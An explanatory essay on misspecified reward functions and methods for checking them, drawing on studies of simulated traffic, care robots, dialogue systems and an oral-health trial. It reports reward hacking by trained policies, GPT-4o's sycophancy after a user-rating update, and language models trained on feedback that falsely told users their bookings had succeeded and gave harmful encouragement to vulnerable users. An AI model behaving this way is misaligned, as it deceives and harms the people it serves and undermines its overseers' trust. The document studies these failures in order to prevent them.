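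By this standard almost every hand-tuned reward function is hackable, so the standard is of limited use to a designer. If a wrong ticket should have earned −30 instead of −10, the pair is hackable, yet the loss was at most one point per call. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy that does great good while earning little written reward, though Skalse and colleagues concede that a program learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and that experiments are needed to determine when it occurs and how bad it is.

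### Stronger learners, worse results

Pan and colleagues ran some of the first systematic experiments of this kind. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks and paired each with an intended one. They then trained neural networks on the flawed functions, with the largest network 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the results by the intended functions.

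| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Did intended reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 policy | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Covid-19 policy | Political cost omitted | Yes | Yes |
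| Video game | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Video game | Survival without shooting replaces points | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Medical risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The traffic task that rewards average speed shows how an abrupt change happens. A program controls some of the cars on a ramp that joins a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Most cars were on the highway and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but people were stuck on the ramp and the average commute became much longer. There is no gradual transition between merging and not merging, so the smaller networks' results gave no sign of the change.

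In the glucose task, the program decided every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The written reward measured the risk of a dangerous episode, while the intended reward was the patient's expected cost, including insulin and emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues priced a visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money unless it takes more than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks were presumably using a lot of insulin for small reductions in risk.

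Wrong weights caused problems in one of four cases, and other flaws in the reward function did so in four of five. This fits the idea that wrong weights tend to do less harm than other flaws, but nine hand-picked examples are weak evidence. The video game with too small a penalty for jerky movement went wrong both when the researchers used a larger network and when they trained for longer.

Written and intended rewards were positively correlated across episodes in most cases, including most of those where reward hacking occurred. A designer tuning by hand could therefore watch 30 simulated sessions, see that the ones with higher returns also looked better, and still have a reward function that goes wrong under stronger optimisation.

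### Language models run the tuning loop

Designers no longer have to tune reward values themselves. A language model can write the reward function as a short program, then revise it based on the results of training a policy with it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used this loop to produce drivers for a racing game. One model wrote the reward terms and set their weights. Another compared pairs of trained drivers using videos and driving data, so nobody had to define a score for good racing, although a person commented on the winner of each round. The result was competitive with a champion-level driver whose rewards experts had refined over a long period.

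*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on a benchmark called BIRD. In most of its searches a language model writes eight reward functions in each of five rounds, and a learning algorithm trains a policy with every one. The researchers tested 30 design choices on nine simulated tasks, mostly for robot arms. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that had scored highest on its own reward function during training
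- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging candidates by task success
- showing the language model four turns of history

Most of the rest, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects.

Later rounds of the search mainly adjusted coefficients, much as a human tuner does. They rarely brought the reward functions closer to the ones supplied with the benchmark tasks. Across four methods and ten tasks, the distance between the two shrank significantly in 1 of 40 combinations and grew in 10, by a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. The policies still improved, which is consistent with the view of reward values as controls for adjusting behavior. On that view, the search is only as good as the score used to evaluate the policies.

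That score can miss serious harm. In one simulated care task from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm with a target force of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. A policy from an automated search achieved at least 75 per cent of the task's reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

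The patient was simulated, and Assistax models bodies as rigid shapes, so the peak force might be lower on soft skin. But it still matters that this force barely changed the reference reward. Averaging probably explains part of this. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if a dangerous force only forfeits the reward for one step, the return drops by about 0.1%. The harm did show up in a separate Assistax reward for respecting the patient's preferences about force, speed and repeated contact. The policy scored poorly on that reward, but the search wasn't maximising it.

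Watching the robot might not have helped. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether they completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but at only 0.36 on the care tasks. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only five care tasks. A plausible explanation for the gap is that viewers can see a tool near an arm but not how hard it presses, and sometimes not even whether it touches. A language model that judged the videos agreed with the benchmark about as well as people did on poor policies, but its average error nearly doubled on the best ones, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cambridge callers also missed more failures as the system improved.

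### A new reward signal in ChatGPT

Most published examples of misspecified rewards come from simulation, but one affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and chooses their relative weights. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o trained with an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

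OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's increased sycophancy to several adjustments that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. A signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on both. If the company adds approval at half weight, the candid reply totals 1.0 and the flattering one 1.05, so training switches from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one.

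These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback is a poor measure of what users want from advice, since they give a thumbs-up before they find out whether the advice was good.

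Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Harms that nobody records

Flattery was visible in conversations that OpenAI could read, but many harms to users are not. Annoyance, for example, appears in a log only if the person acts on it by hanging up, complaining or pressing a button.

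Users sometimes do not object because they cannot see what went wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. (This Williams is not the author of the ticket seller.) In one task the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. These conversations scored well under the reward function, but a real traveller who was told the booking had succeeded would have found out at the airport that it had not.

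People with dementia may be unable to object even to what they see happening, and lost independence is particularly hard to detect. Suppose a resident pauses at the sink and would pick up the soap unaided after ten seconds, but the system prompts them after five. The log will contain a prompt followed by a completed step, just as it would if the resident had needed the prompt.

COACH's penalty for prompts discourages early prompts to some extent, but its return only counts rewards within a single session. If months of early prompts made the resident less likely to start a step alone, the planner would not account for that loss. A trial with six people over eight weeks could not settle whether prompting has this effect.

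### One set of values for different people

Pan and colleagues counted the glucose program as misaligned because they had in mind a patient who struggles to pay for insulin. A wealthier patient might gladly pay more for a lower risk. The written reward would suit that patient better, so whether a reward function is right can depend on the user.

A reward value averaged across people may harm some of them even if the average is correct. Suppose a prompt raises the chance of clean hands by two percentage points, which is worth 6 points at COACH's reward of 300. One resident hardly minds prompts, so the right penalty for each is 1 point, while another hates them, so the right penalty is 8. With the average penalty of 4.5, the system prompts both. The first resident gains 5 points per prompt and the second loses 2, an average gain of 1.5. With separate penalties, the system would prompt only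 the first resident, for an average gain of 2.5. A designer who looked only at the average return would conclude that the system works, because a gain of 1.5 is better than never prompting.

Research on assistive robots long used the same reward values for everyone. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulated six care tasks, including feeding, dressing and scratching an itch. The simulated people differed in their tremors, strength and range of movement, but they all weighed discomforts the same way, with weights such as 0.25 for fast movement, 0.05 for high force near the target and 1 for spilling food or water. The designers could switch a term off for tasks where it did not apply.

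Assistax, which builds on that work, also varies the preferences. Hinckeldey and colleagues sampled 610 combinations of preferred force, preferred speed and dislike of repeated contact, and used them to train simulated patients. Robots trained with some of these patients did worse with patients whose combinations were not in their training, though the gap narrowed considerably when the new patients were similar to the old ones. The robots also had direct access to each patient's preferences as numbers, whereas a real robot would have to ask or infer them. Asking is often hardest with the patients who most depend on the robot.

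A system can also learn to treat people differently in ways the designer never intended. In a simulated counselling task, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users reward harmful encouragement, such as encouragement to return to drug use. The trained model learned to identify these users and gave them harmful encouragement, but still gave the rest appropriate advice. The vulnerable users were easy to identify because the background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such notes, but they reveal a lot about themselves over a long conversation.

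### Does inspection or weak optimisation keep errors small?

A defender of hand tuning could say that these examples involve powerful learners and careless checks, whereas most prompting systems and booking lines are small and their designers check their behaviour before anyone uses them. Krakovna and colleagues give the point about power some support, since a weaker algorithm may never find the loophole that a stronger one exploits.

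Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often stronger optimisation backfires. They generated small environments, paired an intended reward function with written ones that differed from it by varying amounts, and gradually increased the pressure to maximise the written reward. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Early improvements tend to raise both returns, because a system that acts at random makes many mistakes that are bad under either reward function. Once it has corrected those mistakes, it can increase the written return only by changing its behaviour in other ways, which may reduce the intended return.

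In most of these cases full optimisation did no damage of this kind, and in the rest, stopping early would have prevented it. But the designer has to know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that prevented every fall, at an average loss of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule requires an upper limit on how far the written rewards are from the intended ones, which a designer who guessed the values does not have. Optimisation can also be strong in a small system, because smaller problems are easier for a planner to solve exactly, as one did for the 2005 version of COACH.

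Stronger models do not always behave worse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of Williams and colleagues' tasks with 11 language models and made half of the simulated users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the counselling task, but more when they asked a general chatbot about politics or about trying something harmful for the first time. All 11 models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, but the reversal means that a designer cannot assume that a weaker or a stronger model is safer.

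Inspection works well when a fault is frequent and visible. SC noticed his system's extra prompt at once. The BIRD researchers found that policies for a simulated humanoid could earn a high reward for walking while flailing wildly, and raters almost always gave videos of this the lowest mark for naturalness. OpenAI's testers also sensed that something was wrong, but the company made the mistake of trusting the numbers over their judgment.

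A designer who reads only a small sample of conversations can miss rare harms. If a policy harms 2 per cent of users, a designer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 150 conversations, or about 300 if the designer recognises only half of the harmful ones. Reviewing more records does not help if they do not capture the harm, such as the force on a patient's arm in a video.

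## Checking and correcting the values with little data

Reading hundreds of conversations is a slow way to find a wrong reward value. Other checks take much less work, and the easiest can be done by hand with a preference that nobody would dispute. The table lists six methods, ordered roughly by how much human work they require. The last column covers missing features, which changing the weights cannot supply.

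| Method | What people supply | Can it reveal a missing feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Score invented episodes on paper | A few obvious preferences | Yes, if someone thinks of the right episode |
| Check a policy with a model checker | A list of unwanted events | Only if the model includes the event |
| Measure agreement with an expert | Rankings of pairs of episodes | Yes, if no weights fit the rankings |
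| Treat the written values as evidence | Reward values for one or more settings | Sometimes, if the sensors register it |
| Narrow a range with questions | Yes-or-no answers about trade-offs | No |
| Run a trial | Weeks of use by real people | Yes, if the trial measures more than the reward |

### Scoring invented episodes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight checks to the reward functions of 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. In one check, the designer adds up the rewards for two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and sees whether the better one scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

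One of the seven gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage, which a car could offset by moving 0.02 millimetres. A one-kilometre trip that ended in a crash halfway scored about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

The other two functions ranked the pair correctly, but a correct ranking doesn't show how much risk they allow. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

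| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1 |
| Never moving | −100 × 0.01 = −1 |

If a car gets across with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving scores the same as never moving when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Under these values, a car that crashes on one crossing in six, or about once every 110 metres, scores the same as a car that stays where it is.

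The other, stricter function allowed a collision about every kilometre. (The crash return printed in the paper omits a term for speed, but the final figure fits the full formula.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even this function would score driving above parking for a car that crashed almost 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their calculations rest on assumed speeds and distances, but no plausible error in those assumptions would account for so large a difference.

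By the same equation, the designer of the intersection system would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1,800 to accept no more than one crash in 1,000 crossings. A longer time limit raises the accepted crash rate. With a limit of 60 seconds instead of 20 and the penalty still at 10, never moving would score −3, and crossing would outscore it even with a crash on about one crossing in three.

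A program learning to drive may learn never to move if a penalty is very large. Knox and colleagues suggest writing the true penalty into the reward function but training with a smaller one at first and raising it as the driving improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of shaping that is removed before training ends.

A designer could do a similar calculation for COACH in a few minutes. The 2005 values give a reward of 300 for finishing and a penalty of 4 for the mildest prompt. Without discounting, a session in which the person finishes after 70 mild prompts scores higher than one in which the system stays silent and the person never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a prompt at every step, the prompted session scores higher only up to about 30 prompts. A caregiver who cannot assign a value to one prompt could still tell the designer whether 30 are too many.

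Invented episodes can also expose a missing feature. Suppose two cars arrive at the same time, one after a smooth drive and the other after repeated hard braking. If both score the same but every passenger would choose the first, the reward function lacks a feature for comfort. Knox and colleagues also look for two features that count the same harm, such as a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, which both include damage to the car.

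These checks test only the episodes that someone thinks of, and they don't show which episodes a policy will produce.

### Checking a policy for unwanted events

A model checker is a program that calculates the probability of an event directly from a model, instead of estimating it from simulated runs. It therefore takes account of rare sequences that thousands of simulations might miss. Ma (2008), in *Modelling with PRISM of Intelligent System*, applied a model checker named PRISM to a simplified version of COACH and to a similar system for dressing. (This is not the Ma of the racing-game study.)

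The designer specifies an event, and PRISM computes its probability under a given policy. It can also find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce. In the dressing task, a person has to take off their pyjamas and put on a shirt and then a jacket. Some steps lead away from that goal, such as putting the jacket on over the pyjamas. Ma calculated the probability that each of four kinds of user would take at least one such step.

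| Awareness of the task | Response to prompts | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.401 | 0.578 |
| High | Low | 0.224 | 0.431 |
| Low | High | 0.312 | 0.578 |
| High | High | 0.123 | 0.431 |

A designer can use these limits to judge whether further tuning is worthwhile. Reward values only select among policies, so no set of values can bring the probability of an unwanted step below 0.401 for the first kind of user. If the current policy produces an unwanted step in 55 per cent of sessions, better values might help. If the rate is already 41 per cent, the designer should work on clearer prompts or lay out the clothes differently.

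For handwashing, Ma compared eleven policies that differed in how long the system waited before prompting. For users who were aware and responsive, prompting at every step was the best policy with a discount factor of 0.92 or 0.95 and the worst with 0.98. A higher discount factor reduces the penalty for delay, so the system can wait to see whether the person continues unaided.

It also mattered whether the reward function penalised each prompt or gave a bonus for each step on which the system stayed silent. For users who were aware but unresponsive, prompting at once was the better choice under the penalty, and waiting one step was better under the bonus. The two functions led to the same choice after Ma reduced the reward for finishing in the penalty version from 300 to 200. Part of the difference probably arose because a bonus for silence also rewards the system for making a session longer,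 as the extra points per action did in the ticket seller.

These results are exact for the model, but its probabilities were assumed rather than measured from patients. PRISM also did not support POMDPs at the time, so the model assumed that the system could see which step the person had reached. Norman and Parker later described an extension of PRISM to partially observable models. Exact answers are impossible in general for such models, so the extension calculates a lower and an upper bound. If a designer wants the chance of a prompt after the task is finished to stay below 1 per cent, bounds of 0.3 and 0.8 per cent would confirm that it does, but bounds of 0.3 and 3 per cent would leave it uncertain.

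A designer can use the model to compute the probability of an event that the reward function ignores, as long as the model represents that event. For example, a model with no variable for distress cannot give the probability that a prompt will upset someone.

### Measuring agreement with an expert

An expert can supply more preferences than the few obvious ones that paper checks use. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, measures how well a reward function agrees with them. The expert looks at pairs of episodes, or trajectories, and picks the better one in each. The designer then calculates both returns and counts how often the higher return belongs to the episode that the expert preferred:

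TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the expert ties. TAC is a form of the Kendall correlation that Booth and colleagues used, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If an expert has a preference in all ten pairs, and the reward function matches seven, reverses two and ties one, the coefficient is 5/√(9 × 10), or about 0.53.

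In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the TAC score helps people who tune by hand. They recruited 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and ranked 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever a participant changed a weight, the screen showed the new returns for every pair. Six of the 11 participants also saw the TAC score.

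The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights. Agents from the group that saw the score landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. Participants who saw the score also reported about 30 per cent less workload than those who didn't.

The difference in landings is large but uncertain, because the standard error for the group without the score was 20 percentage points, as large as the group's average. With five people, this would arise if one person's weights succeeded nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have halved. The score saved little labour, since participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues responded by training a reward model to maximise a smooth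 version of the score automatically.

The method is still attractive for systems that act on people, because nobody has to train or deploy a policy to get the score. An expert could rank recorded handwashing sessions in an afternoon, and the designer could reuse the rankings after every change to the values. But the score covers only the kinds of episode in the recordings, and a planner may produce behaviour unlike any of them. The designer should therefore add episodes from each new policy and ask the expert to rank those too.

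Rankings can also show that a feature is missing, although Muslimani and colleagues assumed that their eight features were enough. Suppose an expert ranks calls from Paek's two callers, one buying a ticket and one comparing prices for a holiday. The expert prefers two questions to four for the buyer, and four to two for the holiday planner. If the reward function counts only questions and correct tickets, no penalty per question reproduces both rankings. A positive penalty gets only the buyer's pair right, a negative penalty gets only the holiday planner's pair right, and a penalty of zero ties both pairs.

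If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference constrains the weights, so a standard solver can check whether any weights satisfy all the preferences. If none do, the expert may have made a mistake, or the reward function may lack a feature such as the purpose of the call. The designer can show the expert the conflicting pairs and ask how they differ.

### Treating the written values as evidence

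A designer who writes 75 for a successful call has usually tested that value in a particular simulator and liked the result. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a system should treat the number as evidence of what the designer wants in those conditions and remain uncertain about everything else. Their method assumes that designers tend to write values that produce good behaviour where they test them. It then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written values to the values the designer might really hold:

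P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × J(v, w)) / Z(w)

Here v is the set of written values and w is a candidate set of true values. J(v, w) is the return, measured by w, of the policy that v produces in the test conditions. β measures how good the designer is at choosing values. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every set of values the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of those choices sum to 1.

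The telephone example shows how this works. Policies A, C and B succeed in 90, 94 and 97 per cent of calls and take 4, 6 and 9 turns, respectively. Suppose the true value of a success is 20, 75 or 150 turns, each equally likely at first, and the designer chooses from the same three numbers. Choosing a reward of 20 produces policy A, 75 produces C and 150 produces B. With β = 1, the calculation gives the following results.

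| True worth of a success | Chance that the designer writes 75 | Probability after seeing 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 75 turns | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 150 turns | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Given the written value, 75 is the most likely true value, but there is a 43 per cent chance that the true value is different. A true value of 60 would fit the evidence almost as well, because it also leads to policy C. In these conditions, one can infer little from the designer's choice except that policy C looked right to the designer.

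The weights a designer writes give the least evidence about things that never came up in testing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer tests a robot on a map with grass, dirt and a target, and the robot later meets lava. No weight on lava could have changed its behaviour on the first map, so the written weight is no evidence about whether lava is dangerous. The robot draws many possible sets of weights from the updated probabilities and picks the route with the highest worst-case return across them. Some of those sets penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

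In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written weights literally. This was true even when the robot had no feature for lava and instead received 50 raw measurements of each square, which were different for lava than for grass or dirt. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because some lava squares then looked like the target.

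Inverse reward design can therefore protect against some missing features, but only if the sensors detect a difference. COACH tracked a person's hands and the water, so the method would miss that a prompt had upset someone if their movements didn't change. Inverse reward design also responds to uncertainty with caution and doesn't tell the designer which features to add.

Caution can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They also show that planning for the worst case depends on which option is assigned a value of zero. If a prompting system scores silence as zero under every set of weights, it will prompt only when prompting is better than silence under all of them, so one extreme set can keep it silent when a person is stuck. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will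 be more useful than caution alone.

### Tuning for one setting at a time

Hand tuning often has to be repeated because a new value fixes one situation and spoils another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each test environment. The method treats each function as evidence, as in inverse reward design, and multiplies the probabilities to find values that fit all of them.

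In the telephone example, a designer who is happy with policy C values a success at between 50 and 100 turns. Suppose a second telephone line has the same three policies, except that B takes 8.1 turns instead of 9. C and B then break even when a success is worth 70 turns. If the designer tunes that line separately and settles on B, a success must be worth more than 70 turns. Together, the two choices narrow the range to between 70 and 100 turns, without the designer having to find one number that works on both lines.

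Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set weights for a grid world and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Tuning one environment at a time took 51 per cent less time on average than tuning for all of them together, and the resulting values lost 70 per cent less return in new environments. Participants saw the ideal path and adjusted sliders to reproduce it, so the experiments tested their ability to find suitable weights but not to decide what the robot should do.

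In further experiments, the advantage of solving the problems separately was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, each separate problem was as hard as the joint one, and when each contained only two, both methods were easy. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

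The method assumes that one set of true values fits every environment, which may not hold. If the choices on one telephone line imply that a success is worth over 70 turns, and those on another imply that it is worth under 43, no single value fits both. The designer may have misjudged one of the lines, or the callers may differ in an important way that the reward function has no feature for, such as how urgent their calls are.

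In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose which environment the designer should look at next. The program keeps many candidate sets of values that fit the evidence so far. For each possible environment, it estimates how much the designer's answer would reduce the uncertainty about the values, then proposes the one with the largest expected reduction. If a success is worth between 70 and 100 turns, the designer's answer for a line with a break-even point at 85 would cut that range in half, while an answer for a line on which every value in the range leads to the same policy would not narrow it.

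They tried this with 14 robotics experts, who wrote reward functions for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. Over four rounds, the environments the program chose led to fewer collisions, departures from the track, and other faults on new roads than random environments or ones crowded with obstacles. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. For example, the current values produced a crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

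In several environments that the experts rated as revealing, the car's driving was not bad by any of the researchers' seven rules. In some, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. The experts could see that this was wrong, but a count of collisions would not have included it. Similarly, a program could look for simulated patients for whom the candidate prompt penalties give different results and show caregivers only those sessions, so that they might judge ten sessions instead of several hundred.

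Showing designers unusual cases can also reveal a missing feature, because they may see a fault that no slider corrects. He and Dragan explain how to add a feature partway through. The program measures the new feature in all the earlier environments and repeats the whole calculation with one more weight, so the earlier answers still count. But the program needs a realistic supply of environments, and it must solve a planning problem for every pairing of candidate values and environment. That is practical for a simple driving task but not for a POMDP that takes almost 43 hours to solve.

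### Narrowing a range with questions

Some experts can give a range for a reward value when they can't give an exact number. The designer can then look for a policy that does reasonably well across that range. For any value in the range, a policy's regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return. The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret over the range.

Suppose the designer knows only that a successful call is worth between 20 and 150 turns. Each telephone policy has its greatest regret at one end of that range.

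| Policy | Regret if a success is worth 20 turns | Regret if it is worth 150 turns | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Policy C is the safest of the three because it can lose at most 1.5 turns per call. If that loss is acceptable, the designer can stop there. Otherwise, the most useful break-even question is whether turning one failed call into a success is worth 100 extra turns, spread over all callers. If it is, B is the best policy and its regret is zero. If not, C remains the safest choice and its largest regret falls to 1.2 turns per call. Asking the same question about 50 turns then decides between A and C.

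Regan and Boutilier developed this approach for MDPs in which the designer knows the reward values only within limits. Their program computes the minimax-regret policy and asks the expert whether a particular reward value is above a given number. It chooses questions that should reduce the regret, so the expert isn't questioned about values that make little difference to the policy. A real system has too many policies to list, so the program has to search for the combination of policy and reward values that gives the worst loss, which can take a lot of computation.

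The questions can also be tailored to one person rather than a group. Suppose a prompt raises the chance of clean hands by two percentage points, which is worth 6 points under COACH's values, and the right penalty for prompting a particular resident is somewhere between 1 and 8. At worst, prompting is 2 points worse than silence, while silence is 5 points worse than prompting, so prompting is the safer choice. A caregiver could then say whether this resident would put up with a prompt for that small an improvement, which would settle whether to prompt without determining the exact penalty.

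Minimax regret cannot reveal a missing feature. The ranges apply only to values already in the reward function, so an outcome that the function leaves out is treated as worth exactly zero. The guarantee also depends on the true values lying within the ranges. If a success is really worth 300 turns, policy C loses 6 turns per call, four times the supposed maximum.

### From a simulator to a trial

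Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. An electric toothbrush with sensors measures how they brush. Twice a day, before the morning and evening brushing times, a learning program decides whether to send a message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed its reward function to encourage good brushing without burdening users. In outline,

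reward = brushing quality − penalty for burden

The toothbrush measures the first term. The second term serves much the same purpose as COACH's penalty for prompts, and the designers choose its settings. Trella and colleagues built a simulator, ran the learning program with various settings, and compared the results.

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, a 2022 companion paper, describes the data behind the design. An earlier study followed 32 people for 28 days, which gives at most 1,792 brushing sessions at two a day. That study sent no messages, so its recordings could show how people brush when left alone and how much they differ from one another, but not whether messages help or how quickly people tire of them. The designers consulted experts in oral and behavioural health on those questions.

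The best penalty in such a simulator depends on what the designers assume about burden. A low penalty will look best if simulated users never tire of messages, because every helpful message is a gain, but a high penalty will look best if they stop responding after a few days. Designers can test this by repeating the comparison with simulated users who tire quickly, slowly and not at all. A penalty that works fairly well with all three kinds of user is safer than one that excels with only one.

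The best penalty also depends on how the designers score the results. If they count only brushing, the penalty is a tuning parameter, and its best value is the one that produces the most brushing over the whole trial. Burden then counts only if it makes people brush less, so someone who brushes dutifully but resents every message would count as a complete success. If the designers want to spare that person some of the messages, they have to decide how much brushing they would give up to do so, because the simulator cannot determine that tradeoff.

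The plan was to enrol about 70 people for ten weeks, with 140 decisions per person, or about 9,800 in all. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the program in use, which learned during the trial when messages were most helpful. The program could compare brushing after a message with brushing after none, which the earlier recordings did not allow. The sensors also measured the outcome directly, whereas COACH had to infer from video whether a person had finished washing.

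Such a trial tests the assumed responses more thoroughly than the penalty. As with COACH, a high return could mean only that people brushed as the designers expected, because every score includes the same hand-set penalty. To check whether the penalty is right, or whether the reward function omits something that matters to users, the researchers need measurements that the reward function doesn't include. For example, they could record how many people switch off the messages or ask participants what annoyed them.

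Correcting the penalty partway through a trial is awkward because people who joined early and late would have used different systems, so the designers have good reason to try easier checks first. They could ask dentists and patients how many extra seconds of good brushing would justify one more message, then compare their answers with the number of seconds the penalty implies.
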